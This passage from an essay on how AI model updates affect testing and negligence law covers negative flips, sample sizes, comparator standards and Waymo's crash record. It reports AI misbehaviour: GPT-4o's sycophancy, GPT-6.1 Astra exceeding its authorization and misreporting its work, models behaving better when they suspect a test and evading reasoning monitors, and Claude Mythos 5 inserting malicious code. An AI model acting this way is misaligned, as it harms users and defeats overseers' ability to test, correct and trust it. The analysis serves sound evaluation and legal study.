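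Both versions should answer the questions at about the same time, with the system prompt, tools and reasoning effort that customers will get. Saved results from March aren't a safe comparison, because the provider may have changed something since then. The chain should also ask each question several times and compare the March version with itself. If that version has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 cases, about 25 would pass in the first run and fail in the second, and about 25 others would do the reverse, even though nothing had changed.

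The chain then has to score the answers. A program can check whether an answer is in the right format, but judging medical advice takes a pharmacist or another AI model. An AI scorer is much cheaper, but the chain should check a sample of its scores against a pharmacist's. The chain should also use the same scorer for both versions, or a change in the scorer could look like a change in the chatbot.

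Finally, the chain compares the results with its tolerances and decides whether to release the April version. If a problem appears after release, the chain can roll back to the March version, as long as the company hosting the model still offers it.

### Why a better score can hide new mistakes

A negative flip is a test case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the March version passes 800 of 1,000 cases and the April version passes 820, with these results:

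| | April passes | April fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March passes** | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| **March fails** | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| **Total** | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The overall score rose by two percentage points, but 60 answers that used to be right are now wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of old successes that the new version gets wrong, which is 60 out of 800, or 7.5%. The share of changed outcomes counts changes in both directions, so it is 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. (Dividing the 60 flips by all 1,000 cases would give 6%, so anyone comparing two companies' figures should check what each company divided by.)

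The improvement could be luck. If the update was as likely to break a case as to fix one, 140 changes would split at least as unevenly as 60 and 80 about 11% of the time. The 60 negative flips matter more, especially to the pharmacist who stopped checking the chatbot's answers. The chain should have someone read all of them, since one answer might leave out an opening time and another might recommend an overdose.

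Regression tests can count changes in the type of response as well as passes and failures. Abbas and colleagues measure how often an update changes whether the system answers, declines to answer or passes the customer to a person, for example. This could reveal that the April version had stopped referring people to a pharmacist. The measure would be zero if both versions answered and only the April answer was wrong, so Abbas and colleagues recommend using it alongside correctness scores.

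Negative flips are common in real updates. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models on six benchmarks. In the five main updates, scores rose in 29 of 30 comparisons, but every update made some correct answers wrong on every benchmark. For instance, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, while the newer Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The table shows the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5.

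| Benchmark | What it tests | Change in score (points) | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | +8.2 | 27.4% |
| GPQA | Very hard science questions, also multiple choice | +2.5 | 44.9% |
| GSM8K | School math problems | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| MATH | Competition math problems | +19.6 | 6.1% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | +6.1 | 10.4% |
| MBPP | Short programs | +8.5 | 11.7% |

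The highest rates probably exaggerate the problem. Scores on GPQA were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its negative flips may be lucky guesses followed by unlucky ones. The study also took only one answer per question from each model. But luck is a much weaker explanation for the math and programming results, because a guess is very unlikely to produce a working program.

### Can anyone predict which answers will break?

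If a company could predict which requests an update would break, it could send those requests to a person or to the old version. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in the models' calculations. One was the new model's confidence, based on the probabilities it gave its answer. Others measured how much the two versions disagreed about the same text. To rate each sign, they calculated how often it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen case that wasn't one. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect sign 100%.

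On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored between 82% and 85% among questions the old model had answered correctly. When a customer asks something new, however, a company doesn't know whether the old model's answer would be correct. Across all questions, the score fell to between 59% and 63%, probably because low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong. On programming and harder math, signs based on disagreement between the versions were more often useful, though the best sign varied from update to update. Combining several signs rarely worked better than the best one alone.

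Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three examples they report, the better sign caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips. Going back loses some of the new model's improvements, so only one example produced a clear overall gain. That gain was 1.8 percentage points on 164 programming problems, or roughly three more correct answers. Sheng and Lu had chosen the signs after seeing the results.

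The old version's confidence was a poor guide to negative flips in programming, scoring between 44% and 70%, which weakens the case for the simpler approach of testing only the questions that were difficult for it. Most companies couldn't use these warning signs anyway, because using them requires access to a model's internal calculations, which providers of closed models don't offer. The pharmacy chain can find the broken answers in its own test set, but it has no reliable way to tell which answers to untested questions have also broken.

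### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the March version gives a good answer 95% of the time and the April version 93%. The chain wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level), and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the power). The standard formula for the number of cases is:

*Cases per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

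Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. The result is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,200 cases per version. Detecting a fall to 94% would take about 8,200 cases per version, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

The formula assumes that each version answers a separate set of questions. Giving both versions the same questions usually requires fewer of them, since the chain can ignore every case where the result stayed the same. If the update broke 4% of cases and fixed 2%, about 1,200 questions would be enough. Asking 220 questions ten times each gives less information than asking 2,200 different questions, because a model's answers to the same question tend to be similar. Kaplan's test of self-interest has only 30 different questions, so it could miss changes of several points.

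Dangerous failures are often much rarer than this. Suppose the April version answers 3,000 test questions and none of the answers is dangerous. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 (0.999^3000). The chain can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At its current volume of two million conversations a year, that could still mean up to about 2,000 dangerous answers annually.

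As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is three divided by the number of cases. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000, as in the chain's original example, would take about 300,000 cases without a failure, and the result would hold only if the test questions resembled real conversations.

The chain can learn much more from its tests by concentrating on dangerous questions. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a risky combination of drugs, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one out of every 100 of those. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, but if the chain tests only risky combinations, it needs about 300 answers with no failures to rule out a failure rate above 1% for those questions. This works only if the chain knows which combinations are risky and how often customers ask about them, and it misses dangerous answers to questions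 that looked harmless.

### Separate limits for separate risks

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a similar approach for companies that use someone else's model. The company writes a "production contract", a list of measurable rules that the model must follow in its product. It groups its tests by type of risk and scores each group separately, so that an improvement in one can't hide a failure in another. If any group misses its limit, a "compatibility gate" blocks the new version until someone has reviewed it. For a programming assistant, the limits might be a pass rate above 95% for database code, perfect formatting and no security violations.

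Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, on 25 programming prompts, running each three to five times. Code for logins and database queries stayed fairly stable, but results varied more on tasks that required output in JSON, a strict data format. Opus 4.5 put extra information around its output, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Failures like these could break software that relies on the output, but an overall score for correct code could easily miss them.

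The trial shows that sorting tests by risk can reveal useful problems, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. It was small and manual, and some of the comparisons were between a small model and a large one, which isn't an ordinary update. In one case, a database function that Sonnet 4 had written passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have made an unannounced change, but with so few runs, chance is at least as good an explanation.

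They also admit that they chose their limits by intuition. That matters because a company that requires a pass rate above 95% on 100 cases has a more than even chance of blocking a version whose true rate is exactly 95%, and about a one in six chance of releasing one whose true rate is 93%. Testing cannot confirm that a version meets a limit of zero security violations. Even if all 25 prompts had produced five clean answers each, the true rate of violations could have been as high as 2.4%.

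Splitting a test into groups also leaves fewer cases in each. If the pharmacy chain divided 2,200 questions equally among ten types of risk, a group's pass rate would have to fall from 95% to about 87.5% for the chain to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. It makes more sense to use most of the questions on the types of advice that could seriously injure someone. Abbas and colleagues would also set a strict limit on severe harms, regardless of improvements elsewhere, and apply it to each group of people affected, because a safe average can hide a much higher failure rate among, say, customers who don't write in English.

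### Two release decisions at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

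Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its behavior specification, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged it and its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company trusted the positive results and released the update.

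More questions of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because none of them measured the behavior that had gone wrong. People often like being agreed with, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the fault may have made the new version look better in the trial with users.

By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days could affect many people.

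OpenAI also admitted that it had used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block releases. It promised to treat such problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when its only evidence was imperfect measurements or testers' impressions.

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal safety tests. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on both points. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it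 would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

An overall score could have hidden this, since the model had improved in other ways. Earlier progress would also have been a poor guide to the new model's behavior. OpenAI had found that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

The tests worked better in 2026 because they covered the behavior that had worsened and OpenAI was willing to act on them. We can't know whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have hurt anyone. Jain's quoted remarks don't include the model's scores or the limits it missed, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was.

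Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Abbas and colleagues have a similar concern about tolerances, because a company that sets its own limits benefits from making them loose. They want outsiders to help set the limits, or at least want companies to publish and justify them. Published limits would also be useful in court after an accident, where a company might otherwise claim that its results had been good enough.

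### When a model recognizes a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as with customers. That assumption is becoming harder to defend. In the replay of the Mythos 5 hacking incident, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra often showed signs of suspecting a test.

Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does, but takes an unauthorized action in 1% of the tasks it believes are real. Testing would show a failure rate of 0.1%. If the model rarely suspected a test in ordinary use, its failure rate there would be close to 1%, about ten times as high.

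A clean result is also weaker evidence when the model recognizes that it is being tested. If it recognized 2,700 of 3,000 tests, only the other 300 would provide much evidence about its behavior in real use. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. That would allow up to 10,000 failures in a million tasks, compared with 1,000 if the model had recognized none of the tests.

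Comparisons between versions can also mislead. If the old version recognized half of the tests and the new one recognized 90%, the measured failure rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.1% even if the two versions behaved identically in real use. The developer would see a fivefold improvement and might release the new version with fewer safeguards.

Test recognition probably matters much less for the pharmacy's drug questions. Detecting a test won't help a model answer correctly if it lacks the information that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. Recognition is a bigger problem when the model could behave well but sometimes doesn't, as when an agent exceeds its authority or gives a false account of its work. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of those behaviors.

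Developers can make tests harder to recognize by basing them on real conversations, with private details removed, and by building more convincing simulations. They can also read the model's reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. If the model behaves much better in the runs where it does, the overall score is too high. But a model may suspect a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that models in the Astra class could evade monitors of their reasoning, though largely when researchers told them to, and perhaps mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

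A failed test is usually better evidence than a passed one, because it shows that the model can behave badly in some circumstances. But recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. For instance, the newer Claude models in Anthropic's recreated exercise might have been more careful if they had believed the victims were real.

### What a careful developer can know at release

Before the pharmacy chain releases the April version, it can know exactly which of its test cases the update broke. It can be fairly confident that common mistakes haven't become much more frequent, and if it has tested risky drug combinations heavily, it can put a useful upper limit on the rate of bad advice about them. It knows much less about rare failures in other areas, and almost nothing about faults nobody thought to measure.

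A gradual release can fill some of these gaps, though it helps large companies much more than small ones. If the chain gave the April version to a tenth of its customers for a week, it would see about 3,800 conversations, not many more than its 3,000 tests. A failure that happened once in 100,000 conversations would probably not appear. A company with 500 million weekly users could try an update on one user in 1,000 and still reach half a million people. But it would have to look for the right problem, which OpenAI failed to do in its 2025 trial.

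The chain should therefore plan for failures that its tests couldn't rule out. It can keep the March version ready, have a separate program check every answer for dangerous drug combinations, and read complaints closely in the days after release. A clean test wouldn't make a later injury unforeseeable. Whether or not a court would have blamed the chain for skipping the test, the chain would have known from its own figures that up to 1,000 dangerous answers per million conversations were still possible.

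## With whom should an AI system be compared?

The pharmacy chain's tests could not rule out up to 1,000 dangerous answers per million conversations. A court can't tell whether that is careless without something to compare it with. Pharmacists, rival chatbots and the websites that customers would otherwise have read are also sometimes wrong.

Scholars have proposed comparing an AI system with a reasonable human, with whichever is safer of human and machine, with other AI systems, or with everyone who does the task. The choice matters when systems keep changing, because some of these benchmarks stay fixed across updates while others move even if the developer changes nothing. Driving is the best test case because people and machines do the same job on the same streets, and both have crash records.

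### A reasonable human

In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) argues that AI models should behave at least as reasonably as society expects people to behave in the same work. A reasonable person may be more careful than the average person. For example, the average driver may occasionally text at the wheel, but a reasonable driver would not take that risk. Similarly, the pharmacy chain couldn't excuse its advice about warfarin by proving that some pharmacists get it wrong too.

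Rane also thinks the type of mistake matters, not only the number, because people can often understand humanlike mistakes, work around them and limit the damage. Suppose two chatbots each give one wrong dose in 1,000 answers. One confuses drugs that have similar names, and the other goes wrong when a customer mentions a dog. Pharmacies already guard against confusion between similar names, but they wouldn't think to check for errors triggered by mentioning a dog.

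Rane is wary of turning reasonableness into a number, and cites *McCullough v. State* (1983), in which a Nevada trial judge told jurors that proof beyond a reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court rejected this, calling the concept "inherently qualitative". But that was a criminal case about proof, and Hand's formula shows that numbers are more accepted in negligence law.

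This comparator still works well after updates, because what a careful pharmacist would say doesn't depend on which version of the chatbot the customer used. The company also doesn't need a track record for each version.

The main objection to a human standard is that it may be too low. A pharmacist can't memorize every drug interaction, but software can check them all in under a second, so it would be odd to excuse a chatbot for missing one because a pharmacist might not remember it. Rane partly accepts this objection, at least for policing, and treats human standards there as only a lower bound. A court would also have to decide which human to compare the system with. Customers of a pharmacy's chatbot probably expect the care of a pharmacist, but a general-purpose chatbot that answers the same question might be closer to a well-read friend.

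### The safer of human and machine

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, starts from the worry that the law discourages safe machines. When a crane operator drops a steel frame on a passerby through a misjudgment, the victim has to prove carelessness. When a computer running the crane makes the same misjudgment, Abbott argues, the supplier is strictly liable for a defective product. Machines therefore cost more in damages than the people they replace, even if they have fewer accidents. (This may overstate the difference. As Rane notes, American courts often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative.)

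Under Abbott's proposal, a supplier who proves that its machine is safer on average than a person would be liable only for negligence. The court would then look at what the machine did and ignore how carefully engineers had designed it. Average safety determines only which rule applies. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a person overall but only half as safe in the rain. The negligence rule would still apply to a crash in the rain, but the manufacturer would probably lose.

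Abbott's more radical proposal is that courts should judge people against machines once machines are safer than people and practical to use. For example, a child might run into the road 150 feet ahead of a car traveling at 40 miles per hour. If an automated car of the same model would have stopped in about 100 feet, a human driver who hit the child would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. The rule would not apply if automation was unavailable or far too expensive. Abbott (2020) repeats both proposals in *Reasonable Robots*, a chapter of the book *The Reasonable Robot*. Eventually, courts would also judge machines against other machines.

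Abbott thinks a reasonable computer is easier to define than a reasonable person, because an expert can find out what the computer would have done. This argument is fair for braking on a dry road but much weaker for a chatbot that gives several different answers to one question. Updates add a further difficulty, since a stopping distance of "about 100 feet" describes one version of the software. Under this standard, a human driver's legal duty would tighten whenever a manufacturer released better braking software, and she would probably never hear about the release.

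### Other AI systems

An AI system could also be compared with other AI systems. *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that allows for differences between human and algorithmic decisions. Other systems are good evidence of what the technology can do. If three rival chatbots warn customers who take warfarin about ibuprofen, the pharmacy chain can hardly argue that no chatbot could have given that warning.

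In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) objects that many fields have too few AI systems to form a meaningful baseline. This is true even of driving. Waymo voluntarily publishes the number of miles its cars drive without a human at the wheel, but its competitors don't. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, so a court that used this data to compare Waymo with the AI average would be comparing Waymo with itself.

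Chatbots have the opposite problem. There are many of them, but they often run on the same few models and may share the same faults. After *The T.J. Hooper*, showing that the whole industry shares a fault is a poor defense. Evidence that rivals do better should therefore count more against a company than evidence that they do equally badly counts in its favor.

### Everyone who does the task

Diamantis would solve the shortage of AI systems by adding humans to the comparison. An AI system would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than all the humans and AIs doing the same kind of task:

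*Benchmark = (injury crashes by humans + injury crashes by AIs) ÷ (miles driven by humans + miles driven by AIs)*

The table works this out with invented figures for two periods, one with few self-driving cars and one with many.

| | Few AI drivers | Many AI drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Human miles | 900 million | 200 million |
| Human injury crashes | 3,600 | 800 |
| AI miles | 100 million | 800 million |
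| AI injury crashes | 100 | 800 |
| Benchmark (crashes per million miles) | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Result for a system with 2 crashes per million miles | Passes | Fails |

The system that passes in the early period and fails in the later one hasn't changed. In both periods, humans have four crashes per million miles and AIs average one. The benchmark falls only because AIs do more of the driving. At these rates, a system with two crashes per million miles fails as soon as AIs drive more than two thirds of the total miles.

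There is a good argument that this is fair. In the early period, the system mostly replaces human drivers and prevents about two crashes per million miles. In the later period, it usually replaces another AI that has one crash per million miles. Typical traffic would then have produced 1.6 crashes over the same distance, so the system now makes the roads slightly more dangerous. The tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* had not changed either, but radios had become available. A company can also see the benchmark falling and improve its system before the system fails to meet it.

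The argument is weaker if the system still replaces humans. Suppose the company sells its self-driving car mainly in rural areas where nobody else offers one. The car still halves the number of crashes, yet the company pays for every crash the car causes, while a human driver with twice the crash rate pays only when she was careless. Diamantis could reduce this problem by calculating the benchmark locally. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, he expects states would probably adopt the standard, since they collect much of the necessary data.

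Because the benchmark falls, a company that never updated its system would eventually become liable under Diamantis's test for failing to update it. The argument from instability, by contrast, treats updates as a threat to a reasonableness test.

The treatment of victims is harder to defend. Diamantis accepted in the interview that if a self-driving car malfunctions and kills someone, the company would not be liable as long as its AI had fewer accidents than the baseline. Under ordinary negligence law, by contrast, a surgeon with the best record in the country still has to pay if she carelessly leaves a sponge inside a patient. A low injury rate is a good reason to allow a system on the road, but it doesn't show that the system drove reasonably on the day it hit someone. Abbott's proposal handles this better, because the court would still examine the particular act.

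The test also creates a sharp cutoff. If the benchmark is 3.7 crashes per million miles, a company whose cars average 3.6 over 100 million miles pays for none of its 360 crashes, while one whose cars average 3.8 pays for all 380. For a small fleet, chance could decide the result. A system with a true rate of exactly 3.7 should have about 37 crashes in ten million miles, but anything from 25 to 49 would be unremarkable.

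### The careful and competent driver

A combined rate includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Britain has chosen a stricter human benchmark. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without them.

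The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation document published in June, proposes the minimum standard the Act allows, which is that automated vehicles be as safe as careful and competent drivers. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought this too low for machines. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard and that adopting one could delay vehicles that would save lives.

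The department decided against a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain doesn't yet have self-driving vehicles at scale, so there would be too little data for a significant result. Crash statistics also arrive too late to help an official decide whether to authorize a vehicle. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behavior, such as responding to hazards early and adapting to the weather. The department believes safety will improve if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers. That assumption is plausible, but only crash data can confirm it.

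One principle would rule out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Abbott, by contrast, would keep the more lenient negligence rule for a car that was safer overall but hit more white cars. Few people will mind about the color of a car, but they would mind if the extra victims were cyclists or children.

"Careful and competent" is still vague, as members of the public told the government's researchers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete comparator for automated lane keeping: a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. A behavioral test like this suits changing software because an examiner can give every release the same test. The British draft leaves updates to other parts of the law, such as conditions on a vehicle's authorization.

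The British rules are not yet complete. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and Beyond the Vote (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

The United Nations has chosen almost the same benchmark. In June 2026, its vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must also maintain audited safety management systems, monitor their vehicles on the road and record safety data.

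The rules have no single start date, though UN News expected them to take effect in about a month. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to put the forum's global technical regulation into effect through its own rulemaking. The forum also has a separate regulation for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals. A United Nations notice (2026) shows that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and that countries have six months from the notice to object before it counts as adopted. It therefore can't take effect before early 2027, when the Department for Transport expects it to.

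These rules govern which vehicles may use the road and don't directly determine who pays after a crash. A court would probably still treat them as evidence of reasonable care, much as it treats industry safety standards.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the best public record for testing these comparators. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77), and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. The figures count every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

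Waymo chose the methods, but it relied on crash reports that it must file with federal regulators, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar result. The institute studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. It also found 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. In Austin, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small.

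Waymo would easily pass Diamantis's test and so would owe nothing for any of its roughly 180 injury crashes, including those its software caused. The choice of area could matter much more for a less safe system. The human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a system with a rate of 3 would look more dangerous than human drivers in Phoenix but safer than those in San Francisco.

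Comparing Waymo with a careful and competent driver is harder, because Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk ones. In other research, Waymo compares its software with a human who is unimpaired and watching the danger. But nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. To beat Waymo, careful drivers would need less than about a fifth of the average number of injury crashes. That seems unlikely, if only because other people sometimes crash into careful drivers.

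The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for reliable statistics. It also misses dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. If a self-driving car entered a road closed for construction and ignored a police officer's signal to stop, but hit nothing, the company's crash rate wouldn't change.

A behavioral benchmark would identify the mistake immediately. The draft British principles would require vehicles to obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks and to respond safely to the emergency services, and a careful driver would do both. A company can have an excellent crash record even though one of its cars drove unreasonably that day. A court should judge the incident by the car's behavior and use the crash rate mainly as evidence of how much danger the company should have expected.

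### Can anyone count a chatbot's harms?

Diamantis means his test to cover more than cars, but it is unclear what should replace miles for a chatbot. The pharmacy chain's original 20 incidents in two million conversations is a rate of 10 per million. If the chain redesigned its app so that every question opened a new conversation, and customers asked four questions on average, the same 20 incidents would be a rate of 2.5 per million, and the chatbot would look four times as safe even though its answers had not improved.

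The injuries are also difficult to count. A crash leaves damaged cars and often a police report, whereas a customer who starts bleeding a week after taking ibuprofen may never connect it with the chatbot. Even crashes are hard to count. After removing duplicates and false alarms from its reports of self-driving crashes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 were serious enough for a person to report. About half of all crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. There are no comparable records of harm from pharmacists' spoken advice, and many people ask a chatbot questions they would otherwise have asked nobody.

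Rates work better for narrow tasks with known answers. An expert could ask a group of pharmacists and the chatbot the same 1,000 questions about drug interactions. If the pharmacists missed 30 dangerous combinations on average and the chatbot missed 60, the chain would need a good explanation for the difference. The test would measure errors rather than injuries, but the expert could repeat it for every version.

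For open-ended behavior, Rane's comparison with a reasonable person is usually more helpful. Nobody has measured how often human security testers attack strangers' software during an exercise, but a court wouldn't need that figure to find Claude Mythos 5's conduct unreasonable, because a competent tester would not have slipped malicious code into a real project. Cases without a settled human standard are harder. A therapist, a friend and a crisis line volunteer would respond differently to someone who was becoming delusional, and the court would have to choose among them before judging the chatbot.

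### How much driving can one version do?

Every benchmark based on rates needs enough data about the system being evaluated, and updates keep interrupting the data collection. Suppose human driving causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the US average. One frozen version of a self-driving system would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers, by the same zero-failure calculation used for the chatbot's test questions. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

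Waymo's driverless record through June 2026 totals just under 275 million miles, across many software versions and several generations of hardware. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to reach a statistically significant finding about deaths.

If a company's cars drive five million miles a week and get new software every six weeks, each version drives 30 million miles. A version exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 72% chance of causing no deaths before the company replaced it, so a record of no deaths would be very weak evidence that a version was safer than human drivers.

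This is a serious problem for Abbott's proposal. In one of Abbott's examples, Tesla predicts one death per 200 million miles, but the cars cause one per 50 million, so the court returns to strict liability. If each version drove only 30 million miles, a version with that higher death rate would still have a 55% chance of causing no deaths. The court would rarely discover the error unless it combined data from several versions.

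Injuries are much easier to measure because they are more common. Over 30 million miles, human drivers would have about 113 injury crashes at the rate in Waymo's benchmark, while Waymo's cars would have about 20. Luck couldn't explain such a gap, so a court could compare a single version with human drivers.

Comparing two versions with each other is harder. If one had 20 injury crashes and the next had 25 over the same distance, chance could easily account for the 25% increase. Diamantis's test would run into this difficulty as AIs took over more of the driving. A system with 2 crashes per million miles would have 60 crashes in 30 million miles. That is clearly better than a benchmark of 3.7, which implies 111 crashes. If the benchmark falls to 1.6, it implies 48 crashes, and a system that exactly met it would still have 60 or more about one time in 20. As the standard becomes stricter, each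 version needs a longer record to show whether it complies.

### When may earlier versions count?

The obvious solution is to pool the records of several versions. Waymo does this, and argues that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain. It also notes that researchers often combine several manufacturers' systems when they study a technology such as automatic emergency braking.

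Pooling data across versions makes sense for Waymo, which is trying to measure how its service as a whole has affected safety. But it can badly mislead a court assessing one version. Suppose earlier versions drove 240 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million, and the latest one drove 30 million at twice that rate. The pooled rate would be 0.74, only 11% higher than before and still 80% below the human benchmark. Someone injured by the latest version would have to contend with an excellent safety record that came mostly from earlier versions.

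A company that wants to rely on miles driven by an older version should therefore have to show that they are still relevant. It could run both versions through the same simulated scenarios and check that the new one brakes, yields and keeps its distance at least as well. A change to the passenger screen would hardly matter, but new software for detecting pedestrians would need thorough testing before the old pedestrian record could count. The new version's own record, however short, should also be consistent with the old one.

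The conditions have to match as well. A car's record on city streets is weak evidence of how it handles a freeway, even if the software is identical. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' reservation that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's cities also have little snow, so its record couldn't establish much about winter driving in Minneapolis.

If the update changed some relevant behavior but not most of it, the court could give the old record partial weight. Suppose the earlier versions drove their 240 million miles without a death, and the new version has driven 30 million miles without one. If the old miles count fully, the highest plausible death rate is about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. If each old mile counts as half a mile, that rate rises to 2, and if the old miles don't count at all, it is 10. The weight given to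 the old miles largely decides the outcome, so the company shouldn't choose it after seeing the results. An expert could set it beforehand, based on how much of the software had changed and how well the new version did in the simulations.

An earlier version's record is weaker evidence for a chatbot than for a car, because even an update that raises a model's overall score can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. The pharmacy chain could reasonably pool the records of two versions that differed only in how they greeted customers. After a change of model, the old record would be only weak evidence that the new version would perform well.

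A court should apply whatever rule it adopts to failures as well as successes. A company that relies on 240 million miles driven by earlier versions can't also dismiss a dangerous fault in one of those versions as a problem with different software. If the company has fixed the fault, it should be able to prove that the fix works, and then both the failure and the repair belong in the record.

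## How can a court judge a version that has been replaced?

A court can't weigh the record of other versions until it knows which version caused the harm. In the pharmacy example, the woman who took ibuprofen with her warfarin reaches trial three years and 36 updates later, when nobody can open the chain's app and see what she saw. She has to reconstruct the system from records that mostly belong to the companies responsible for it.

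### Which records does the plaintiff need?

| What she has to show | Best record | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot told her | Saved conversation or screenshots | The chain, or the woman herself |
| Which weights produced the answer | Log of the version that handled her request | The model's provider |
| What instructions it had | Dated copy of the system prompt | The chain |
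| Which settings and tools were active | Configuration and release logs | Both companies |
| What the companies knew | Test results, complaints, release approvals | Both companies |
| That the advice injured her | Medical records, her own testimony | The woman and her hospital |

The conversation and the medical records can show that she received bad advice, followed it and bled. The version matters mainly for the remaining step, connecting the advice to a precaution a careful company would have taken.

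The date alone may not identify the version. If the chain released its update gradually, two customers who asked the same question on the same afternoon could have gotten answers from different versions. A log that records only a model alias may not identify the version either, unless the provider also recorded which version the alias pointed to for each request.

Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects causation to be the hardest element for plaintiffs in AI cases, partly because updates and retraining make it hard to identify the system that caused an injury. Plaintiffs who don't yet know which company was responsible can sue several and use discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, to find out what each company controlled. Och, a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, also thinks version control and audit trails help defendants. If the chain can prove which version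 the woman used and how it had tested that version, it may end a weak claim early.

### The duty to preserve evidence

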